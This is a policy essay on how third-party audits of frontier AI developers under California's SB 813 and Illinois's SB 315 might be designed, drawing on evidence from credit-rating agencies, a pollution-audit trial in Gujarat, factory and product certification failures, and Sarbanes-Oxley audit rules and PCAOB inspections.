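A presumption is safer than a full defence, because the injured person's lawyers can attack the certificate. If they showed that the verifier skipped obvious tests, the certificate would lose its value, so developers would have some reason to avoid careless verifiers. To show this, the lawyers would need to see the verifier's records. Legislators could also make verifiers liable for negligent work. Hadfield and Clark note that the law deliberately shielded credit-rating agencies from liability for their errors before the 2008 financial crisis.

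The signed version of SB 813 avoids these dangers by offering developers very little. A company could probably already show a court a good audit, as the Consumer Attorneys pointed out, so few developers are likely to buy one just because the law now says it is relevant.

### Insurance

An insurer could charge verified companies lower premiums or refuse to cover unverified ones. It has a better reason than a developer to care about the quality of verification, because it pays the claims. An insurer that accepts certificates from a lenient verifier will lose money if the companies that verifier approved cause more accidents, so it may keep its own list of trusted verifiers.

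The incentive may be small, though. If a developer pays $2 million a year for insurance and verification earns a 20 percent discount, the developer saves $400,000 a year. That might cover a limited audit but not a moderately thorough one.

Insurers also care only about losses they would have to pay. With a policy limit of $100 million, an insurer would bear 1 percent of a $10 billion disaster. It would therefore push its clients much harder to prevent ordinary claims, such as those over wrongful rejections by hiring software, than to prevent a catastrophe. And like a government measuring outcomes, it can learn which verifiers are reliable only where claims are frequent.

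### Public contracts

Governments can refuse to buy AI that no approved verifier has checked, even without a general mandate. They can also decide which verifiers to accept, which largely stops sellers from shopping for a lenient one. California already requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content, as Fox-Sowell reported, but SB 813 does not require state agencies to favour verified products.

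The incentive works best on companies that depend on government customers. A vendor of software for screening benefit claims may have few other customers. A frontier developer that earns most of its money from private businesses could more easily give up a state contract, or it could seek verification only for the version it sells to the government.

The rule may also make the government wait longer for a product or pay more for it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 892, which would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had adopted a procurement standard for them. Newsom vetoed it, partly because he expected delays and higher expenses for critical projects. Officials under pressure to finish a project also have a reason to accept any certificate without checking how good it is.

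### Competition between credit-rating agencies

Credit ratings provide the best evidence on whether competition makes private verifiers lenient. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds. The company usually chooses and pays the agency, as with most AI audits. Financial regulators also relied on ratings in their rules, so a company could benefit from a high rating even if investors doubted it.

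Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business, and politicians repeatedly called for more competition. Competition increased when Fitch, a much smaller agency, merged with a rival in 1997, bought two more in 2000 and became a serious third choice. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's growth as a natural experiment. They examined how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed as Fitch's market share rose, which it did more in some industries than in others.

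The ratings got worse by three measures. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch was stronger. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely, which suggests that they held less of the information investors cared about, since investors demand a higher yield from a borrower they think may default. The ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. This last result matters most, because higher ratings alone could mean that companies had become safer.

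Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations. An agency with a secure share of the market has more reason to protect its reputation by being strict than one that may lose clients to a rival. Companies can also approach several agencies and use the one that gives the best rating.

A serious weakness of the study is that Fitch did not enter industries at random, and whatever helped it grow in an industry may also have affected ratings there. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found that the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings disappeared once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. The Fitch case therefore gives reason to worry about competition, but it does not prove that competition lowered standards.

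Hadfield and Clark could fairly reply that the credit rating agencies' record was not a test of their system, since no government measured the agencies' accuracy and withdrew licences from the least accurate. They cite the agencies as a warning about missing oversight. But defaults are public and frequent enough to count, so ratings are much easier to check afterwards than judgements about an AI system. If competition can weaken rating agencies, it could more easily weaken AI verifiers when nobody can tell for years that they were wrong.

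California's scheme gives the state little warning if that happens. An approved verifier must report each year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but not on how many clients it passed or failed. The agency could ask for those figures when it writes its criteria. Developers could also be required to disclose every verifier they approached, so that a company could not try three, publish only the most favourable report and hide the other two.

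## Do auditors paid by the companies they check tell the truth?

Critics of private audits argue that auditors always end up favouring the client, because they want to be hired again next year and learn to write what the client wants to read. Supporters answer that independence depends on the rules, and that a law can change who picks the auditor, who pays and who checks the work afterwards. Both sides cite scandals such as Enron and Wirecard, but no one can tell from a scandal alone whether different rules would have prevented it. A randomised trial with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, provides much stronger evidence.

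### How Gujarat's audits worked

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered outside audits of heavily polluting plants because inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

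The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed members with degrees in chemistry, biology and engineering, and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing an inaccurate report could lose its certification, and a plant that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off.

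Regulators, auditors and plant managers all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but visiting a typical textile plant three times and having a laboratory analyse the samples cost about $800, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review, and industry tried unsuccessfully to have the courts abolish the audits on the grounds that nobody followed them up.

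### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
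3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average was still $900.

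Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants still audited under the old rules. The auditors there did not know their work might be re-checked, so their reports show how they normally behaved.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If auditors were inventing results, they would probably choose a number that passed without looking too good, so Duflo and colleagues counted the readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The table gives the results for plants under the old rules.

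| Particles (mg per cubic metre) | Auditors' reports, per 100 plants | Re-checks, per 100 plants |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 112.5** | 20 | 22 |
| **112.5 to 150 (just under the limit)** | 73 | 19 |
| **Above 150 (illegal)** | 7 | 59 |

The auditors passed 93 of every 100 plants, but re-checks showed that only 41 should have passed. At least 52 of the 93 passes were therefore false, and nearly all the false readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit. The re-check readings did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply.

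Particles were an extreme case. Across all eight pollutants, auditors under the old rules passed about 85 readings in 100, while about 56 passed in the re-checks. Under the new rules, the figures were about 67 and 62. The gap therefore fell from 29 readings in 100 to about 5, or by roughly 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since assigned auditors still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

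Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing result at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so the new rules had not only attracted more honest firms. This is strong evidence both that auditors do not always side with the company they check and that professional certification does not keep them honest when that company hires and pays them.

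### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

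Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from about 57 to 60 percent. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, but a plant that goes from ten times the limit to five times is still breaking the law.

Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the plant received a closure warning or lost its utilities more than 70 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent of the time for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution in this case, but the regulator was already willing to punish it.

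The estimated average fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but those figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### What the trial cannot show

Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If a central fund pays auditors but plants still choose them, plants will look for lenient ones. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, auditors will skip the measurements. Re-checks do less good if auditors can still win contracts by being known as lenient.

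The evidence on some parts of the new rules is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors under the old rules also reported more accurately after a recent re-check at one of their clients, apparently because they realised they could be re-checked again. Higher pay alone probably did little, because taking proper measurements cost an auditor about $520 more than skipping them, and the new fee was only about $420 higher than the old average.

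The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors and re-checkers might have started to collude if it had run longer. The new rules did nothing about plants that avoided audits altogether. Roughly three in ten plants filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but others risked a penalty.

The most important limit on applying the pollution evidence to AI is that pollution is easy to measure twice. Two teams with the same instruments can test the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar numbers. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way. If a developer says a model fails a certain cyberattack test, a second team can rerun the test, provided the developer keeps the same version available. But no instrument can measure whether a company's safeguards are adequate or whether its staff feel able to report problems. Two honest auditors could disagree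 about either, so a regulator could not base auditors' bonuses on whether they got the right answer.

### Factory audits for global brands

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from distant factories often hire firms to check for child labour, unpaid wages and unsafe buildings. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory and adjusted for the year, the size of the audit team and the number of earlier audits.

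The average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 0.6 fewer, or 8 percent, when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid. They also reported 4 percent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Friendship with the managers may explain this, but a returning auditor may also look for the same problems and miss new ones.

Auditors' skill mattered as well as money. Teams found 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their most highly trained member had taken. Having a team member with a postgraduate degree made no clear difference. Teams that included women found more violations than all-male teams, possibly because many workers were women and spoke more openly to other women.

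An 8 percent difference is much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Even when a factory paid for its own audit, a large customer usually read the report, whereas in Gujarat the outside reader was a regulator that barely looked at the reports. If so, a company that only pays its auditor distorts the audit less than one that also chooses the auditor and is the only attentive reader of the report.

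The study is weaker than the trial in two ways. Nobody assigned the payer at random, so something else about a factory may have changed when its payer did. Short and colleagues also had no re-checks to show the true number of violations, and both kinds of audit may have missed many. They mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 under a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits.

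### The PIP breast implants

Case reports can show how audits fail but not how often, because audits that work seldom make the news. Two well-known cases involve fraud by the client, which is harder for an auditor to detect than ordinary carelessness at a factory.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants for almost two decades before investigators discovered that it was passing off cheap industrial silicone as a medical product, as Reuters reported in *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). The implants carried the CE mark, and PIP had appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as the notified body to check its quality system.

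TÜV Rheinland said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and that it never had to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued it in Germany for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone, according to a case summary by Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers.

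Her claim reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It did have to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, but an auditor that doesn't examine devices or invoices is unlikely to find such evidence. The EU's newer medical-device regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

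The PIP case therefore differs from Gujarat, where auditors reported numbers they had not measured or knew to be wrong. TÜV Rheinland could carry out the checks it thought the law required and still certify a fraudulent manufacturer. Changing who paid it would have given it less reason to avoid awkward questions, but would not by itself have widened its duties.

### The Peanut Corporation of America

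Salmonella from the Peanut Corporation of America made more than 700 people ill in 2008 and 2009 and may have contributed to nine deaths. Earlier in 2008, the audit firm AIB International had rated the company's plant in Georgia "superior". The peanut company had hired and paid AIB, and it knew when the auditor was coming. Kellogg, one of the peanut company's customers, relied on the audit.

Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from them both times. Documents about these visits came out at a congressional hearing in 2009. The comparison is imperfect because Nestlé and AIB went at different times and not always to the same plant. But Nestlé's inspectors worked for a buyer that would have suffered if they had missed something, whereas AIB worked for the seller.

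The auditor's dependence on the client was only part of the problem. Managers had shipped products after tests found salmonella, and a court later sentenced the company's owner to 28 years in prison. An auditor who arrives on an agreed day and reads the records managers provide may miss such shipments, even if someone other than the company pays for the audit.

### Ways to break the tie

Reformers have proposed five main ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. The evidence for them is uneven.

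| Remedy | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator assigns the auditor** | Gujarat trial, as part of the package | The regulator may choose badly or give in to political pressure |
| **A common fund pays the fee** | Gujarat trial, as part of the package; factory audits suggest that the payer matters | Companies can still shop for a lenient auditor if they choose it |
| **Auditors rotate** | Small effect for individual auditors in factory audits; a three-year limit on firms did not save Gujarat's old system | The next auditor also wants the contract |
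| **Someone re-checks the work** | Gujarat trial, as part of the package, with signs of a separate effect | Judgements are harder to repeat than measurements |
| **Injured people can sue the auditor** | PIP litigation shows that it is possible, but not that it makes auditors more careful | Courts act after the harm, and slowly |

Assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose them, does the most to stop a company from rewarding leniency. This is harder to do for frontier AI than for textile plants, because an auditor may need months to understand how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive. So few firms are qualified that a regulator might have only two or three acceptable candidates for each developer, but choosing among them would still be better than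 letting the developer decide.

A common fund would be simple to run. If six developers each needed a $1 million audit, the regulator could collect $6 million and pay auditors at a set rate. The rate has to cover the cost of the work, as the cheap audits in Gujarat showed. If the regulator paid only $300,000 for each $1 million audit, even a randomly chosen auditor would have to cut corners.

Rotation is popular because it leaves the rest of the system alone, but if the company picks the replacement, it can pick another lenient auditor. Short and colleagues advise brands to insist on new individual auditors, which an audit firm can arrange without giving up the client. Rotating whole firms is more disruptive, though California's greenhouse-gas rules require companies to change verifiers every six years. For AI, changing the people regularly and the firm less often would preserve more of what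 auditors have learned.

Random re-checks deter false reports best when an auditor has many clients. If each audit has a one-in-five chance of being re-checked, an auditor who files false reports on ten companies has about an 89 percent chance that at least one will be re-checked. With three companies, the chance is about 49 percent. Frontier auditors will have few clients, so random re-checks would not deter them enough. But with so few developers, a regulator could afford to repeat part of every audit. Redoing a fifth of the work on six audits of $1 million each would cost about $1.2 million a year.

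Liability to third parties gives an auditor a reason to care about people who never signed its contract. The French cases against TÜV Rheinland show how uncertain such liability can be. A court found the company liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that second ruling in 2018. In January 2021 the Versailles appeal court found that the company had not breached its duties, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* recounts.

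Four weeks later the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence came to the opposite conclusion. It said TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, DW reported in *PIP breast implants* (2021). The court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, about €40 million in all. In 2024 the highest court again held that a certifier could be liable, because it should have carried out unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by the circumstances, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

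PIP had closed 14 years earlier. Liability that comes so late, and that two courts can assess so differently, gives an auditor little guidance on how carefully to work today. It could also deter small specialist evaluators, who could not pay €40 million. Legislators could reduce both problems by specifying the checks an auditor must perform and holding liable only those who skip them.

### What Illinois chose

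Illinois adopted none of the five. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The act does not require rotation or re-checks, and it creates no private right to sue, though it leaves existing legal remedies in place. Its penalties for missing audits and false statements apply to developers, and it sets none for auditors who do careless work.

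The law relies on restrictions and disclosure instead. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules prohibit the crudest arrangements, such as a bonus for a clean report. They don't address the usual problem, which is that an auditor who writes a harsh report may not be hired again the next year. Gujarat's plants could put pressure on their auditors without offering a bonus, because they could hire someone else.

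The disclosure rules are more promising. An auditor must name the people who did the work, describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and explain how it handled conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report. Over several years, outsiders could compare auditors and notice one that never finds problems. A developer has more reason to hire a respected auditor if customers and insurers read these reports, much as a factory's audit matters more when a brand is waiting for it. However, the developer makes the redactions, and they may hide details that readers need.

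Developers can also try out an auditor before the duty begins in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, suggests a trial audit to find and fix problems early. This is sensible preparation, but the act does not appear to require anyone to publish the result, so a developer could use a trial to learn how strict an auditor is and then hire another.

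Brundage and colleagues propose some protections that would fit the Illinois system without changing who pays. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for favourable auditors, and people who move between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting certain work. No trial has tested these measures, and the developer would still hire the auditor.

Illinois could go further by expanding a charge its act already allows. The state's emergency management agency can bill each large developer for a share of the cost of running the law. Legislators could add audit fees to that charge and have the agency assign the auditors. These changes would put two of the Gujarat reforms in place before the first audits are due, and the charge could also pay for re-checks.

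## What happened in finance when audits were required, inspected or lifted

Opponents of compulsory AI audits say they would cost more than they are worth. The nearest thing to a test of that claim comes from finance, where legislators have imposed audit duties on some companies, lifted them from others, and created a regulator that inspects the auditors. Many of these rules depend on a company's size, so researchers can compare similar companies above and below the threshold.

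### Enron and the audit of internal controls

Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships it kept out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged Enron. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators began examining the company, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients.

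Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but the act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors.

The most disputed part of the act is section 404, on internal controls. These are the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment cannot also send it. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess and report on these controls, and section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to attest to the managers' assessment.

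In an ordinary audit, an auditor checks whether a company's figures for the year are right. The attestation under section 404(b) also requires the auditor to check whether the company's procedures would catch errors in those figures. Companies exempt from section 404(b) must still have their accounts audited, so studies of the exemption measure the value of adding this extra audit to the usual one. The extra audit is fairly similar to the AI audits in recent bills, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety procedures.

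### What the new duty cost small companies

When section 404 took effect, companies could postpone complying if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. A company with a float of $80 million therefore had to comply, while a very similar one with $70 million could wait. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Foreign companies with a float under $700 million could delay only the auditor's attestation, which helped Iliev separate the effect of the auditor's work from that of the managers' work.

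Companies that had to comply reported more cautious earnings, as Congress had intended. But compliance also had real costs, and on balance it lowered the market value of small companies. Investors seem to have thought the better accounts were not worth the expense.

The study's main weakness is its timing, because companies were then documenting their controls for the first time. Supporters of section 404(b) argued that the work would become cheaper once companies only had to maintain them, according to a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. In 2007 the PCAOB also replaced its first, very demanding standard for these audits with one that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest areas. Iliev's result is therefore good evidence about the first years of an audit mandate but weaker evidence about later years.

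Some companies stayed under the $75 million threshold on purpose, by investing less or paying out more cash to shareholders. This avoidance is a drawback of the rule, and it also makes companies just below the threshold less comparable with those just above it.

Other researchers agree that small companies carried a disproportionate burden. Gates and Leuschner (2007), in *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, reviewed the early studies for the research organisation RAND and found qualified support for the view that the act hurt small firms, at least initially. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that small companies still paid proportionately more for the controls audit after the 2007 reform, but they add that this doesn't prove the costs exceeded the benefits.

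The duty may have reduced innovation too. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (Gao and Zhang, 2019) used the same $75 million line and found that companies subject to section 404 later produced fewer patents, and that other inventors cited those patents less. The effect was larger at companies that were short of money or faced a high risk of lawsuits. This gives some support to NetChoice's warning to Illinois legislators that compliance spending would come at the expense of better AI. However, the companies in the study were tiny compared with the developers that SB 315 covers, most of which can raise money easily.

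### What small companies lost when Congress exempted them

Congress made small companies' exemption from section 404(b) permanent in 2010, according to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013). These companies still had to report on their own controls, but this was a form of self-certification because nobody outside the company checked the report.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, put dollar figures on the result for 2007 to 2014. To estimate the savings, they compared how much audit fees had risen at exempt and non-exempt companies since 2003, as freewritings.law (2018) describes. They reached three totals:

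- Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees.
- Companies that wrongly reported effective controls lost $719 million in operating performance, because they did not fix the weaknesses.
- Share prices were $935 million too high for a time, because investors did not know about the weaknesses.

The $935 million is mostly a transfer, because when the price eventually fell, the people who had bought too early lost roughly what the sellers had gained. Adding it to the $719 million would put the exemption's cost at more than four times its savings, but that would overstate the loss to the economy. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, and it is still nearly twice the savings.

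Even that comparison is uncertain. No auditor had examined the exempt companies' controls, so Ge and colleagues had to estimate which companies had misreported and how much better they would have done otherwise. Bad management can cause both poor controls and poor profits, and an auditor cannot fix bad management. The estimated savings are probably too low, since they leave out the time of the company's own staff. GAO found in 2025 that both those internal costs and the auditors' fees for section 404(b) are hard to separate from a company's other spending.

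Iliev's findings and those of Ge and colleagues may be compatible. Iliev measured the initial effect of introducing the audit, whereas Ge and colleagues studied a later period, when the audit would have been cheaper and weaknesses had had more time to do damage. Every exempt company also saved on fees, while the losses fell on those with undisclosed weaknesses. A well-run small company could reasonably resent paying for an audit whose benefits came mostly from catching weaknesses at other companies.

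### British companies that could choose

Requiring every company to have an audit can also deprive lenders of information, because they can no longer tell which companies would have chosen one voluntarily.

Britain gradually exempted small private companies from the audit of their annual accounts, which made it possible to test this idea. It raised the turnover limit for the exemption from £90,000 in 1994 to £5.6 million in 2004. *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) studied companies before and after they could choose whether to be audited. The data covered 5,139 companies, according to an article Lennox wrote for ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body.

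The study focused on companies that were audited both before and after audits became voluntary. Their credit ratings rose, even though the audit gave lenders no more assurance than before. The only new information was that the company had chosen to be audited. Companies that stopped being audited saw their ratings fall, both because their accounts had lost an outside check and because dropping the audit looked bad.

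Some of this may have other causes. A company that keeps its audit may be planning to expand, and one that drops it may be short of cash, which a rating agency could learn in other ways. A credit rating is also a prediction, so the result doesn't show that companies with voluntary audits defaulted less or that the others' accounts became less accurate.

For AI, the finding is the best evidence for leaving audits voluntary. Brundage and colleagues observed that Meta, Mistral and xAI had worked with outside assessors less consistently than their rivals. That difference is the same kind of signal, and it would be harder to see if every developer had to be audited. A mandate need not remove it completely, because a developer could still buy a deeper audit than the law demands. But the signal only protects people who can act on it. A British bank that distrusted an unaudited company could charge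 it more or refuse the loan, whereas someone harmed by an unaudited AI model may never have dealt with its developer.

### The proposal to exempt most listed companies

In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a much wider exemption from section 404(b). Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* reports that only companies in the SEC's largest size category would still need the auditor's attestation, and that the minimum float for that category would rise from $700 million to $2 billion. The SEC estimates that the proposal would newly exempt 26.7 percent of registered companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*.

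The SEC hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for this kind of relief and welcomed the proposal in *SEC Proposes Significant Relief for Small and Mid-Size Companies*. Companies would still need internal controls and would still tell investors how well they work, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) explains, but only managers would vouch for the controls.

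The research on small companies gives little support for going this far. GAO found that larger companies spend more on compliance in total, but smaller ones bear a heavier burden relative to their size. The cost argument therefore weakens as companies grow, while the number of investors who could be misled rises.

The proposal would also exempt newly public companies for five years, whatever their size. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) notes that this would include GE Vernova, which has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It counts as new because General Electric spun it off recently, and its auditor already attests to its controls. Georgiev calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need an attestation, which would cut the number that do by 58 percent. He thinks the evidence that this would produce more public companies is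 mixed at best.

### How the PCAOB checks the auditors

An audit duty is worth little if auditors do the work badly, and before 2002 American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB now inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. An inspection goes roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, mostly those that look risky, plus a few at random.
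2. Within each one they examine the areas that matter most to the accounts, very often revenue. They read the auditor's working papers and question the staff.
3. The firm gets a draft report and has 30 days to contest it.
4. The board publishes the final report. Criticisms of the firm's own quality control stay secret if the firm fixes them within a year.

The commonly quoted figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, named after a section of the inspection report. Such a deficiency means the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate among all audits is probably lower than the rate they report.

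Like the Gujarat re-checks, these inspections work best when auditors don't know which of their audits will be inspected. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors had chosen, and its staff then improved the paperwork for them. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating in staff training exams.

### Whether inspection made earnings more credible

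When a company announces a profit that surprises investors, its share price should move more if they trust the figure. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, 2020) uses the size of this reaction to measure credibility. If a surprise of the same size used to raise a share price by 2 percent and now raises it by 3, investors presumably trust the announcements more.

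PCAOB oversight reached companies at different times, depending on which firm audited the company, when inspectors first examined that firm and when the company's financial year ended. Gipper and colleagues could therefore compare companies already under oversight with those not yet under it. Once oversight began, investors reacted more strongly to earnings news and traded more when annual reports came out.

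The staggered dates matter because the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley took effect in the same few years, and a simple before-and-after comparison could not have separated its effects from those of inspections. However, the study measures how much investors trust the accounts, and they might trust inspected accounts more than they should.

Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) examines auditors' behaviour more directly. Some foreign governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, even though local firms audited companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors in countries that refused. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. Countries that block foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, but together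 the studies give good reason to think that inspecting auditors improves their work, at least when the inspector is serious.

### Better audits or a gentler inspector

Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that inspectors examined parts of 780 company audits at 143 firms in 2025. The deficiency rate fell sharply almost everywhere. The table combines Jha's figures with those from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) and an earlier Thomson Reuters article.

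| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All inspected firms** | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| **Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC)** | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| **EY alone** | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| **BDO** | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| **Grant Thornton** | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes the fall to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent. The sceptical CLS Blue Sky Blog essay *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of a fall this large happening by chance at about 1 in 14,000. Something other than chance caused the fall, but it may have been a change in the inspector rather than in the audits.

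The essay suggests that the board, or the SEC above it, removed findings that the staff had proposed. Its evidence is circumstantial. The four firms' reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, and the PCAOB published no explanation of the improvement alongside the reports. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation about a process that the law keeps secret.

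Some evidence suggests that audits did improve. The PCAOB's preliminary results already showed improvement at the largest firms in 2025, well before the board approved the final reports. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, though they have far less political influence than the Big Four. However, the SEC had new leaders by then, and regulators elsewhere did not see the same progress. A 2025 survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions found a slight increase in problems, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether audits improved, because deficiency rates also fall when inspectors become more lenient. Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, would be a useful independent check in a few years.

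Inspectors still found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

### The PCAOB's position in 2026

The PCAOB's inspections are easy to distrust because the board has had to defend its existence. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Ellis (2026) reports that the board's budget has also shrunk, and according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog essay, the SEC required a substantial reduction in staff.

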